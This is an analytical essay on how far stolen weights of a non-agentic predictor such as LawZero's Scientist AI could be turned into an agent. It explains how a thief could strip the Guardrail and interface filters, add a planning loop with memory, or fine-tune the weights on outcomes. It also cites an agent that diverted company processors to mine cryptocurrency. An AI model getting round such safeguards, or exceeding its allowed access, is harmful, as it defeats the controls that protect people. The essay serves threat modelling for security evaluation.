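# How far a stolen non-agentic predictor can be turned into an agent

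## What a non-agentic predictor is and what a thief would hold

A non-agentic predictor is an AI model that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true and pursues no goals. The assistants and agents that most people know as AI, by contrast, carry out tasks by writing, searching, running programs or sending messages. Some researchers see predictors as a safer route to very capable AI, because a system without goals has no reason to mislead its users. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build a predictor called Scientist AI.

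A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which are stored in files. Anyone who copies the files has the model without paying for the training and can run it in ways its developer never intended. A developer who plans to store or release a predictor therefore needs to know how harmless it would remain if stolen, which depends on what the files contain.

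### From a statement to a probability

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the central component of Scientist AI, the Predictor, with a weather forecast. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, the Predictor outputs 0.05, its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Given the same sentence, a language model, the type of network behind today's chatbots, estimates how likely each possible next word is.

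Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the output as Q(y | x), the probability of a statement y given a context x. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is a broad prior over causal models of the world (for instance one that favours shorter descriptions) and D_n is a fixed set of n observations. In words: start with many possible explanations of how the world works, reweight them by how well they account for the data, and read off how probable y is on what remains. Q only approximates this target, and the target itself can be wrong if the data are thin. The function is also stateless. Each answer depends on the current query alone, and nothing carries over to the next one.

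The Predictor must also handle interventional queries, which are questions about what would happen if somebody took an action, rather than what seeing the action would indicate. Bengio and colleagues require this for one kind of action in particular, the release of the Predictor's own answers, because publishing a price forecast can move the price. LawZero expects the Predictor to handle a broader range of actions, because predicting well takes a model of how the world works, and such a model should also yield the consequences of actions when someone asks for them. This ability may be the most valuable thing in the files for a thief, since choosing well among actions depends largely on knowing what each would lead to.

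### Facts and records of claims

Ordinary training text comes from people who wrote it to persuade, entertain or coordinate. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, that a model trained directly on such text learns how its writers pursued their goals as well as the facts. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the data before training, a step it calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results go in as factual statements. Everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a named source said something, with the venue and date.

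Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². Contextualization turns that sentence into a true report of what the FAQ said. Whether the Earth really accelerates upward remains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the Predictor must estimate from the rest of the data, and it should assign the claim a probability near zero. Adding many flat-Earth pages to the data would improve the Predictor's estimates about the people who write them, but need not change its estimate of the planet's shape.

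Contextualization is meant to train the model to treat written expressions of ambition, fear or deceit as evidence to explain, without rewarding it for continuing them in the same spirit. How well this works is an open question, since Bengio and colleagues specify only a set of requirements, not a finished algorithm. The records of what people planned, promised and lied about stay in the dataset, and an accurate Predictor has to be good at forecasting the people behind them. The weights therefore contain, by design, knowledge of how agents behave, even if the model has no disposition to behave like one.

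### Two learned parts and two made of code

The Explainer is a trained model that works alongside the Predictor and generates a small set of statements that might bear on a query. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor then scores the steps, and averaging over several proposals can give a better answer than a single pass through the network. Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the generator and do not require it to be neutral, because the Predictor evaluates whatever it proposes.

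The Scaffold is ordinary code. It calls the Predictor and any other tools, and it determines what leaves the system. The Guardrail is the Predictor put to a further use inside that process. Before the Scaffold releases an answer, it obtains two more estimates: the probability p₁ of some specified harm if the answer goes out, and the probability p₀ of the same harm if nothing does. It withholds the answer when

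ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α,

where α is a threshold that the designers set. LawZero works through a toy case in which a user asks whether an unspecified procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55 percent, and the chance that releasing this figure causes harm at 30 percent. LawZero gives no baseline; if the harm had a 1 percent chance anyway, the left-hand side would be about 3.7. LawZero treats 30 percent as far too high for a toxin, and the Scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" in place of a number.

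Only the Predictor and the Explainer consist of learned weights. The Guardrail's risk estimate also comes from the weights, but the comparison with α and the refusal are code. Bengio and colleagues note that the trained Predictor never outputs "noprediction", and that they do not intend to deploy it on its own because this could lead to misuse. Someone who copies the weights need not run the Scaffold or the Guardrail. A short program that loads the network and passes it the toxin question would return 0.55. Chatbot developers usually train refusals into the weights, so a thief needs some further training to remove them, but the Predictor would not need this training because it has no such refusals.

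The limits that Fornasiere and colleagues propose for a public interface have the same weakness. Users could ask questions only in the register reserved for facts, and another instance of the system would filter out questions about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in their position. Both limits are enforced outside the weights, so a thief can bypass them. A thief would still need the query format, including the syntax that marks facts and interventions. Someone with the files and no documentation would have to reconstruct it, but the published work describes it in outline, so this seems likely to delay them but unlikely to stop them.

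### Which components of agency are in the weights

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree with three components:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email and execute code.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it favours winning over losing. A classifier fitted to its data by the usual likelihood measure does not, though it would acquire a preference if its designers counted one class double.
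- Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. If the project succeeds, bare Predictor weights would score high on intelligence. They have almost no affordances, because files on a disk do nothing and a running Predictor only returns a number. Their goal-directedness should also be close to absent. Contextualization is meant to help keep it that way, as is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards, ranks or selects candidate models based on the effects of their deployed answers. Bengio and colleagues use conditions of this kind to derive a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor. The bound applies to the model behind its Guardrail and does not cover deliberate misuse.

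So an outsider can supply the components that the weights lack. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but "can easily be given goal-directedness" through scaffolding, training on instructions or rewards. The legitimate design relies on the same possibility. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that places Scientist AI within a wider scheme of safeguards, describes an external scaffold that receives the assigned goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. A thief would write a different scaffold with a different goal and leave out the Guardrail.

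*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical online post, goes further, claiming that enough intelligence can lead to the other two components "trivially". A thief does not need that to be true, because a person can give the Predictor a goal.

### What the evaluator has to estimate

A base model is a model that has had predictive training but no training to assist or act. Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights, using examples of the desired behaviour or rewards. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries out outputs, and those that lead to reward become more likely. Consequence-invariant training forbids this kind of RL in the developer's training run, but it can't prevent someone else from using RL on their own copy. A scaffold, with a lowercase "s", is any ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and connects its outputs to tools, memory or actions, without changing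 the weights. LawZero's own Scaffold is one example, with the Guardrail built in.

The evaluator then has to estimate how much agency somebody could add to the stolen weights, and what resources and skill that would take. Agency needs a measure, such as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the resulting system completes at a stated success rate. The resources include computing, training data and the number of calls to the model that each decision takes. The skill required could range from connecting published software to running a training programme that few groups could manage. A yes-or-no verdict on non-agency is not much use here, because two predictors may both be non-agentic when stolen but need very different security if one programmer could convert the first in a weekend while the second would occupy a laboratory for a year.

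### The state of the project and the evidence that stands in for it

LawZero has given no public sign that it has trained a Predictor at scale. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with each component being tested at increasing scales. The July paper by Bengio and colleagues presents arguments and proofs but leaves its assumptions to be tested in concrete implementations. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, and LawZero (2026) announced dedicated computing infrastructure that would let it pursue its research at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, gives 2027 as the date for the first demonstration of working products. That month, LawZero's *Research* page listed no results from a trained Predictor, only experiments with existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Smaller,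 unpublished prototypes may well exist.

In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Predictor does not start from a language model, but they suggest experiments that fine-tune one on contextualized data. A prototype built that way would have learned to continue human text before it learned to estimate truth, and it could retain some of the earlier ability. An evaluator should therefore ask what a prototype was trained from before relying on the label "non-agentic".

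For now, evidence on how far a thief could turn a stolen predictor into an agent has to come from language models and from learned world models in games and robotics.

Language models are the closer match in breadth. They too learn by prediction from a large body of human writing, and Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could use the same architectures, data and computing. They also argue that a good Predictor could reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. For a given opening, one would ask it for the probability of each statement that the text continues with a particular word. They have not verified this in a trained system. A language model emits text, which software can read as a plan or a command, whereas a thief with a Predictor must supply candidate statements, rebuild a text generator from it or steal the Explainer as well. Results from language models may therefore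 overstate how easily one could attach tools to a Predictor. They may also understate how well the resulting agent would choose, if the Predictor forecasts consequences more accurately than a language model of similar size. Tests on base models are the most relevant, because chatbots have already been trained to assist.

A learned world model in a game or a robot takes in the current state and a possible action, and predicts what comes next. For planning, this is close to the Predictor, because the model forecasts and separate code compares the forecasts and picks the action. The setting is much easier, though, because the rules of the game or the joints of the robot fix the list of possible actions, a score expresses the goal as a number, and mistakes in simulation do little harm. Many of these models learn from data that an agent collected while pursuing reward, and many predict the reward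 along with the next state, so they are less disinterested than the Predictor is supposed to be. Experiments with them can isolate what a planner adds to a model that only predicts, but they provide less evidence about open-ended questions in ordinary language, where the thief would have to work out what the options are and what counts as success.

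## What the claim of non-agency covers

A developer who calls a predictor non-agentic may be making any of three claims:

- The training claim: training gave the model no goals, because nothing in the process favoured one outcome in the world over another.
- The weights claim: the finished network contains no goals from any source.
- The system claim: the network and the code around it, as somebody runs them, pursue no goals.

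Calling a predictor non-agentic can be a claim about its training, its weights or the system it runs in, and one of these claims can be true while another is false. A network may pick up goals from the people whose writing it imitates, even if nobody ever rewards it for achieving something. A network without goals may run inside a program that uses it to pursue a goal. After a theft, the training claim is still true of how the network was originally trained. The weights claim, if it was true, stays true until the thief trains the model further. The system claim depends on the code the thief writes.

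LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, a blog post, draws a similar line between explicit and implicit agency. Explicit agency comes from a loop around the model that keeps prompting it until the task is done, and anyone who inspects the system can see the loop. Implicit agency consists of drives inside the network that no designer specified. LawZero attributes these drives to the imitation of human text and to the RL that usually follows, which strengthens goal-directed behaviour. One of its examples comes from a December 2025 preprint by Alibaba researchers, which describes an agent that opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. LawZero acknowledges that studies tend to record signs of unintended drives without establishing where they come from, so its account of the causes is unproven.

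Scientist AI is meant to prevent implicit agency. A thief who writes a loop adds explicit agency, and nothing in the weights is designed to stop that.

### From a rule for training to a bound on danger

The safety argument that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 works from the training claim towards the weights claim. It starts with consequence-invariant training, in which developers may not use the effects of deployed answers in the training objective, the rule for updating the weights or the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model. This applies whether they have observed those effects, predicted them or merely wished for them. The model may still learn to forecast consequences. Training can penalise it for misjudging how likely a flood is, but not for giving an answer that led to a flood. If the developers later observe what a deployed answer caused, they may add the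 observation to the dataset for a new training run, as one more record for the model to explain.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper on Scientist AI, describe a preference between two outcomes as breaking a symmetry between them. The 2026 paper gives this idea a mathematical form. Let σ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. One example would swap the two sides of a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, along with everything that would follow from each side. Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled question. Training is consequence-invariant when, for every such σ,

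ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}),

where ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1}) is the probability that a training step turns the predictor Q_{t−1} into Q_t. Training of this kind cannot favour the worlds in which the coin lands heads, because it would have to push a relabelled model equally hard towards tails.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has the corresponding symmetry. A useless predictor that returns 0.5 for every question also has it, so the property is separate from accuracy. A newly initialised network will almost certainly lack it, so they impose it on the training process rather than on the network. They concede that it would be hard to test from the model's behaviour, and they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule.

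Training that favours no outcome could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the rest of the argument concerns how likely that is. The training objective J measures how far a predictor is from the posterior, and it is zero only when the two agree on every question. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors with nearly the same J into "loss bands". Predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate overall but make their errors on different questions.

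Next, the designers name a harmful event H, such as the system copying its own weights to an outside server. For each predictor Q, the quantity a_H(Q) is the amount by which deploying it behind the Guardrail raises the log-odds of H, over the whole deployment, compared with never answering at all. Q counts as dangerous when a_H(Q) exceeds a limit A_safe, which the designers also choose. The theorem states that

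ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

- ν_t(dangerous) is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t.
- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

Suppose, for illustration, that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and that training makes dangerous Predictors at most a thousand times more common there. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a million. This is because the probability within each band is at most the product of these two factors, C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands cannot exceed that product. The bound is only as good as the case for thinking that both factors are small, which rests on argument rather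 than measurement.

The argument for R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that acts as the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user, always in the dangerous direction. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20000. Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors are likely to share causes, since a network that misunderstands a single concept may get thousands of related questions wrong. Their appendix derives a dangerous fraction that shrinks exponentially under idealised geometry, but they warn that the effect can collapse if the objective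 barely penalises the harmful errors.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing towards H, so training could make danger more common only through accidental correlations. Nobody can compute either factor in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a low estimate of R_shell, but finding none would not confirm it.

Readers who doubt the claim about C_bad can rely on a weaker result instead. With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. The condition a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe still needs a separate check, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect.

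The theorem bounds harm and only indirectly supports the claim about the weights. A Predictor counts as safe if it has a hidden preference that never raises the risk of H, and as dangerous if it has no preferences but its mistakes happen to combine to raise that risk. The theorem would imply that the weights are unlikely to contain a harmful goal, provided that pursuing the goal takes many coordinated misjudgements of risk.

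### What theft does to the premises

Copying the files doesn't affect these premises, because the copy is the same function with the same training history. Any confidence the developer had in the weights therefore carries over to the copy. The premises start to fail when the thief runs the model differently or changes it.

The rule against training on consequences also still holds after a thief removes the Guardrail and adds a loop, since neither step involves training. But the thief could break it without changing any weights. The rule covers the choice among saved versions of the model, so a thief who stole several versions and kept whichever performed best in an agent would be selecting on consequences. Fine-tuning on outcomes breaks the rule outright. Bengio and colleagues say that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions with the world falls outside the setting they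 analyse and brings back the pressure that the design is meant to exclude.

R_shell depends on what counts as dangerous, and the theorem counts only harm that gets past the Guardrail. Suppose it instead counted the harm from a Predictor that answers every question for somebody who wants H to happen. Coordinated errors would no longer be necessary, because this person needs correct answers. The accuracy that supports the safety argument while the Guardrail is in place would therefore help a thief once it is gone. Nearly every Predictor in the most accurate bands could be dangerous in this sense. Since R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, it would approach 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. The same is true if code running in a loop asks the questions instead of a person.

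R_shell also assumes that training starts from random weights, so the intuition that a random network is unlikely to carry out a complex plan doesn't apply to a prototype built on an existing language model. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to build a first guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and to train from scratch only in the longer term. Such an interim model could be useful, but the 2026 theorem would provide little information about what its weights contain.

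C_bad concerns what training does, so it matters again only if the thief resumes training. Bengio and colleagues compare a dangerous Predictor to a needle in a haystack, which an optimiser can find reliably only with a signal that it is getting closer. C_bad was expected to be small because the original training lacked that signal, but the thief can supply it by rewarding progress towards a goal. Fine-tuning on recorded examples of agents at work would be a less direct route. It involves no reward, but it trains the model to continue behaviour that it was only supposed to explain. If somebody chose the examples because they succeeded, that choice also introduces a preference for certain outcomes.

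The Guardrail's guarantee applies to a particular deployment, and it no longer holds if a thief deletes the Guardrail. A thief who kept the Guardrail would still weaken the guarantee by adding a loop, because the analysis compares releasing an answer with withholding it and assumes that little happens when the system withholds one. A program that responds to each refusal by rephrasing the question or trying another action violates that assumption. After fine-tuning, the Guardrail would be even less reliable, because its risk estimates come from the weights that the thief has altered.

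Two further conditions concern memory and oversight. The Predictor is stateless, which Bengio and colleagues count as some protection against strategies that unfold over many queries. The network stays stateless inside a loop, but the loop can give the whole system a memory by writing earlier answers and new observations into the next query. The 2025 paper treats a persistent state as necessary for keeping a goal, but a text file stating the goal would be enough if the program added it to every query. The 2026 design also requires explicit, audited criteria for every choice the surrounding code makes, and nobody would audit a thief's criteria, even if they were explicit.

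### What the designers exclude

Bengio and colleagues limit their claims similarly. Their argument covers misalignment that arises inside the Predictor. It excludes the deliberate use of an honest Predictor to cause harm, adversarial queries, and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the Predictor. They state in the abstract that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and later note that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. The intended design is itself such a system, and in an example from *AI Safety* its scaffold proposes installing a software patch. So the designers commit to the training claim, argue for the weights claim, and do not make the system claim in general.

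The 2025 paper warns more directly that bad actors could turn the non-agentic AI into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes, and that a user might also do so inadvertently. It describes a program that repeatedly queries the AI for what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer and feeds back the resulting observations. These observations could also give the system situational awareness (knowledge of its own position in the world), which the paper says the Scientist AI lacks by design.

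To keep Scientist AI from being turned into an agent, Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 using another instance of it as a guardrail, putting security measures around the system, and relying on laws and treaties. They stress that technical measures alone will not be enough. Once someone has stolen the weights, the security measures have failed and the thief can run the model without the guardrail, so laws and treaties are the only safeguards left.

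The same paper argues that removing any one of the three components of agency would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI restricts two of them, affordances and goal-directedness, for redundancy. This is a sensible safeguard against accidents, because two separate things would have to go wrong. It protects much less against a thief, who can supply both components with a single program.

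### Where agency lies

Whether the stolen Predictor counts as an agent at that point depends partly on the definition of "agent", which people disputed well before Scientist AI. One long-standing distinction is that a tool works out a plan and reports it to a person, while an agent carries the plan out itself. On this view, both can use the same planner, and replacing "display the plan" with "carry out the plan" turns the tool into an agent. The definition affects the claim about the system but doesn't settle what the weights contain.

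The claim of non-agency has a weak point, because publishing a forecast can change what happens. A forecast that a bank will fail may prompt the withdrawals that make it fail, while a reassuring forecast may keep it open. Either would be accurate if published, so accuracy is not enough to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the Scaffold rather than the Predictor. The Scaffold may, for instance, pick the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, but a thief's code could pick whichever forecast was more profitable.

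*Tools want to become agents*, an online post that predates Scientist AI, raises a different problem. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The most powerful of those resources may be the AI itself, so for almost any goal the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This needn't be explicit in the plan, which could have this result as a side effect or lead people to consult the tool constantly and follow its advice. The post describes the tool as "motivated" to bring this about, but the argument doesn't need that assumption, because an accurate answer to a planning question would be enough even if the weights contained no goal.

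In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create a lasting agent, just as Google Maps gives directions only to the place requested. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan does not limit what the plan contains. The post's author also conceded that the argument is only certain to hold in a toy setting and that how far it generalises is an open question. For Scientist AI, the risk falls mainly on honest operators, who might adopt a plan without noticing that it gives the system more autonomy. Even then, something else would have to propose the plan, because the Predictor only assigns it a probability. A thief already intends to build an agent, so does not need the suggestion.

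The 2025 paper reopened the question of whether training or use makes a system an agent. One objection starts from the paper's example of a goal-directed system, a chess program. Someone could instead train a network only to classify chess moves by quality. The network would become a player as soon as someone used it to play its top-rated moves, even though the network itself had not changed. If so, inspecting the weights alone cannot establish that a system is not an agent, and the claim about the weights is less informative than it sounds.

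The argument for looking at training is that training determines what a system's outputs are good at causing. The more the training signal depends on distant outcomes, the more likely it is to produce a dangerous agent. At one extreme, a system takes many actions a second and learns over years from a company's share price. RL for today's language models is far less extreme, with shorter tasks and looser ties to the outside world. At the other extreme, training scores each output directly and ignores what it leads to. This position concerns the weights claim and treats the training claim as the best evidence for it. It allows for exceptions, such as a model that never receives a reward but learns to copy a system that did.

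It also suggests a more precise way to tell the two apart. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so they have to change when people plan to respond differently. The right answer for an honest predictor does not depend on what the listener will do with it, except when a forecast is self-fulfilling. By this test, an unchanged Predictor inside a thief's loop is still not an agent. If the thief gives the loop a new goal, the program asks different questions and takes different actions, but the Predictor gives the same answer to the same question. The system as a whole counts as an agent, because its actions change with the goal. After fine-tuning on outcomes, the Predictor's own answers may also start to change, and then the claim that the weights are not an agent is in doubt too.

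The two sides disagree less about stolen weights than they seem to. Someone who thinks training determines whether a system is an agent can accept that a feedback loop written in code could in principle produce agency as dangerous as that from long-horizon RL, and people who emphasise use can agree that training affects whether goals appear without anyone adding them. They still disagree about very capable models. A powerful enough predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and systematic errors in its picture of the world might work like persistent goals even if nobody could identify a hidden goal. The designers' answer is the coordination argument behind R_shell, but no experiment has yet tested that argument on a trained Predictor.

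An evaluator worried about theft doesn't have to settle that disagreement first. If a Predictor accurately estimates how likely each of several actions is to succeed, its estimates in effect rank those actions. The thief still has to supply the list of actions and a program that takes the top-ranked one.

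## Planning with an unchanged predictor

The simplest program of this kind is a planning loop, which asks a world model what each possible action would lead to and takes the action that scores best. One round of the loop has five steps:

1. List the actions available now.
2. List the outcomes that matter, and give each a utility U, a number for how much the thief wants it.
3. For each action, ask the Predictor how likely each outcome would be if somebody took that action.
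4. Multiply each probability by the utility of its outcome, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total.
5. Observe what happens, add it to the context and start again.

In symbols, the loop picks

a* = argmax_a Σ_y U(y) · Q(y | x, do(a)),

where x is the context so far, the outcomes y exclude one another, and do(a) marks an interventional query. The do(a) matters because people take actions for reasons. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, those who receive it may die more often than those who don't, even if it helps them. A loop that asked only what tends to happen when patients receive the drug would avoid a treatment that works.

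Suppose a courier firm uses the loop to choose a route. The Predictor gives a van a 90 percent chance of arriving by noon on the motorway and a 70 percent chance on the coast road. On-time delivery is worth 100 euros and the motorway toll is 30, so the motorway scores 60, the coast road scores 70, and the van takes the coast road. If on-time delivery were worth 200 euros, the motorway would win by 150 to 140. The Predictor gives the same probabilities in both cases, because the goal is a number in the program.

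A thief may not need a list of outcomes. If the goal can be written as a single statement, with a utility of 1 if it comes true and 0 otherwise, an action's expected utility is the probability of that statement given the action. The thief then needs only one query to evaluate each action.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the ideal case of a predictor combined with a planner. Its predictor considers every computer program that could be producing the agent's observations, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and discards any program that the observations contradict. Its planner looks ahead to a fixed horizon, averages over what the agent might observe after each action, and assumes that the agent will also choose the best action at every later step. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider all possible programs, but AIXI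 shows that prediction and choice can be separate. The predictor forecasts reward along with everything else, and only the planner chooses actions to increase it. The posterior that the Scientist AI Predictor approximates has a similar form. If training succeeded, a thief would have an approximation of AIXI's predictor and would need to write only the planner.

### Steering a random walk

A planning loop can be added to an example that Bengio and colleagues use to show what consequence-invariant training prevents. A marker moves one step left or right each turn along a line of whole numbers. Before each move, the system publishes a forecast q of the chance that the marker will go right. The forecast sets the actual chance, which is q limited to the range from 1/4 to 3/4. (The printed formula gives 1 − q, but their remark that every forecast in this range comes true requires q.) As with the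 forecast of a bank failure, accuracy alone can't determine which of these forecasts to publish.

Left and right are mirror images in this world, and a consequence-invariant Predictor has to respect the symmetry. If Q(right | z) is its forecast when the marker is at position z, then

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

To steer the marker to 5 from any position, such a Predictor would have to forecast a move to the right from −3 with probability above 1/2. By symmetry, its forecast probability of a move to the right from 3 would then be below 1/2, which pushes the marker away from 5. At 0 the probability must be exactly 1/2, so the forecast gives no push. The Predictor therefore cannot steer the marker to 5 or to any other fixed target except zero. Bengio and colleagues point out that the symmetry does not prevent steering to zero, because pushing towards the centre from both sides is symmetric.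 They also say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the query language can express, which they do not analyse.

A program can also run the same Predictor in a loop, with 5 as the target. Each turn, the program queries the Predictor for the probability of a step to the right if it published 1/4 and if it published 3/4. An accurate Predictor returns 1/4 and 3/4, which satisfy the mirror symmetry. The program publishes 3/4 when the marker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 when it is to the right. The marker then drifts towards the target by an average of half a step per turn, so from 0 it takes ten turns on average to first reach 5. In the long run it spends about 78 percent of its time within one step of 5.

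The Predictor is unchanged, and every forecast the program publishes is accurate. The thief could send the marker to −5 instead by changing one number in the code. In a second version of the example, the line becomes a ring and the marker starts at a random point on it, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't favour any position. The loop would still work, because the answers to its two questions are the same at every point on the ring. The training rule keeps preferences out of the forecasts, but the loop only needs the forecasts to depend correctly on the action.

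### How far ahead a loop can plan

In the random walk, the Predictor is exactly right and one step of foresight is enough. Real forecasts contain errors, and these add up over a long plan. Suppose the loop plans H steps ahead and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, so the most it can collect is H. Suppose also that the forecast of the next state is never off by more than e in total variation, the largest gap between the real and the predicted probability of any event. This has to hold for every state and every action. The loss from planning with the imperfect forecasts then has a limit:

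- The loop knows the current state, so there is no forecasting error in the first reward. After one transition the forecast is off by at most e, after two by at most 2e, and after t by at most te.
- An error of te in the probabilities changes the expected reward at that step by at most te. Adding up 0, e, 2e and so on to (H − 1)e gives an error of at most eH(H − 1)/2 in the value of any plan.
- The loop may overrate a poor plan by this much and underrate the best plan by the same amount. The plan it chooses can therefore be worse than the best by at most eH(H − 1).
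- As a share of the maximum reward H, the loss is at most e(H − 1).

For e = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.9 percent of the maximum over 10 steps and 9.9 percent over 100. Over 1,000 steps the limit is 99.9 percent, which rules out almost no possible loss.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual bound is too loose over long horizons, because it keeps adding errors even after they exceed the total probability available. They instead track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions, which is multiplied by at least 1 − e at each step. In the case above, their method limits the loss to 0.9, 9.6 and 73.5 percent. In their worst case for judging a single plan, the real world gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, but the model wrongly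 assigns a small chance at each step to falling into a state that gives no reward.

A planner may do much better than these limits. If forecast errors shift the estimated value of every option by the same amount, their ranking does not change. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine-learning agents, proves that the planner still picks the best option whenever that option's lead over the next best is more than twice the error in the estimated values.

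The thief can also reduce H, the number of forecasting steps, by making each step cover more time. "Hire a contractor to build the warehouse" might be one step that takes a year. Or the loop could skip the intermediate states and ask the Predictor directly whether a whole plan would succeed. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* bounds the loss from such direct estimates at twice the error of the estimate, however many steps the plan has. That error may be large, since the network must work out in a single answer what a simulation would work out in stages. A Predictor that takes arbitrary statements allows both methods, while many learned world models can only simulate forward.

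Long plans also take a long time to find. With 10 options at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. If the goal is one statement, each plan takes one query. At ten queries a second, the thief's computers would check every five-step plan in under three hours, but every ten-step plan in about 32 years. Planning for different observations along the way takes even more queries. If each action can have three results, the five-step tree has 30⁵ branches, or about 24 million. Practical planners therefore sample some of the plans and concentrate on the promising ones.

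### Planning with learned models in robotics and games

The closest published match to this loop is a robot system from Meta, described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a video model on more than a million hours of internet video to fill in missing parts of clips. The model predicted an internal representation of the scene rather than pixels. Such a representation can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass.

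This model could predict how a scene would continue but had no input for a robot's actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze its encoder, the part that turns images into representations, and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on top. They trained it on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm and the recorded positions of the arm's gripper. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards and no task or success labels. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the representation of the next scene from the current scene and a movement of the gripper.

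The planner receives the goal as a photograph. At each step, it samples possible movements, predicts the result of each, and measures the distance between the predicted representation and the photograph's representation. It keeps the best candidates, samples again near them, and repeats this ten times. The robot then makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

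Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65 percent of trials and a box in 25 percent, and completed a pick-and-place task in 80 percent of trials with the cup and 65 percent with the box. Octo, a model they had further trained to imitate recorded robot movements, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent of trials on the two pick-and-place tasks. The samples are small and, oddly, the system succeeded more often at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one. But the gap between planning and imitation on pick-and-place is too wide for a few lucky trials to explain.

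Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action on one consumer graphics card, with 8,000 sampled candidates. The same procedure with Cosmos, a video generator that Assran and colleagues adapted to the robot, took four minutes per action with 800 candidates and never completed a pick-and-place task. The computing time a thief needs would therefore depend heavily on how quickly the stolen model makes predictions.

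The planner also had human help. For pick-and-place, Assran and colleagues supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In their comparison of planners, the search looked only one action ahead, so the researchers supplied much of the long-range plan through the intermediate photographs.

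Searching before every action becomes impractical in a game such as Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) represent each input as 23 keys that are up or down and one of 121 mouse movements, which gives about a billion possible inputs. Experienced players need around 24,000 inputs, or 20 minutes, to find a diamond. Their Google DeepMind system, Dreamer 4, practises inside the world model to learn a policy, a rule that maps each situation directly to an action. It does most of the computation during training and needs no search when it plays.

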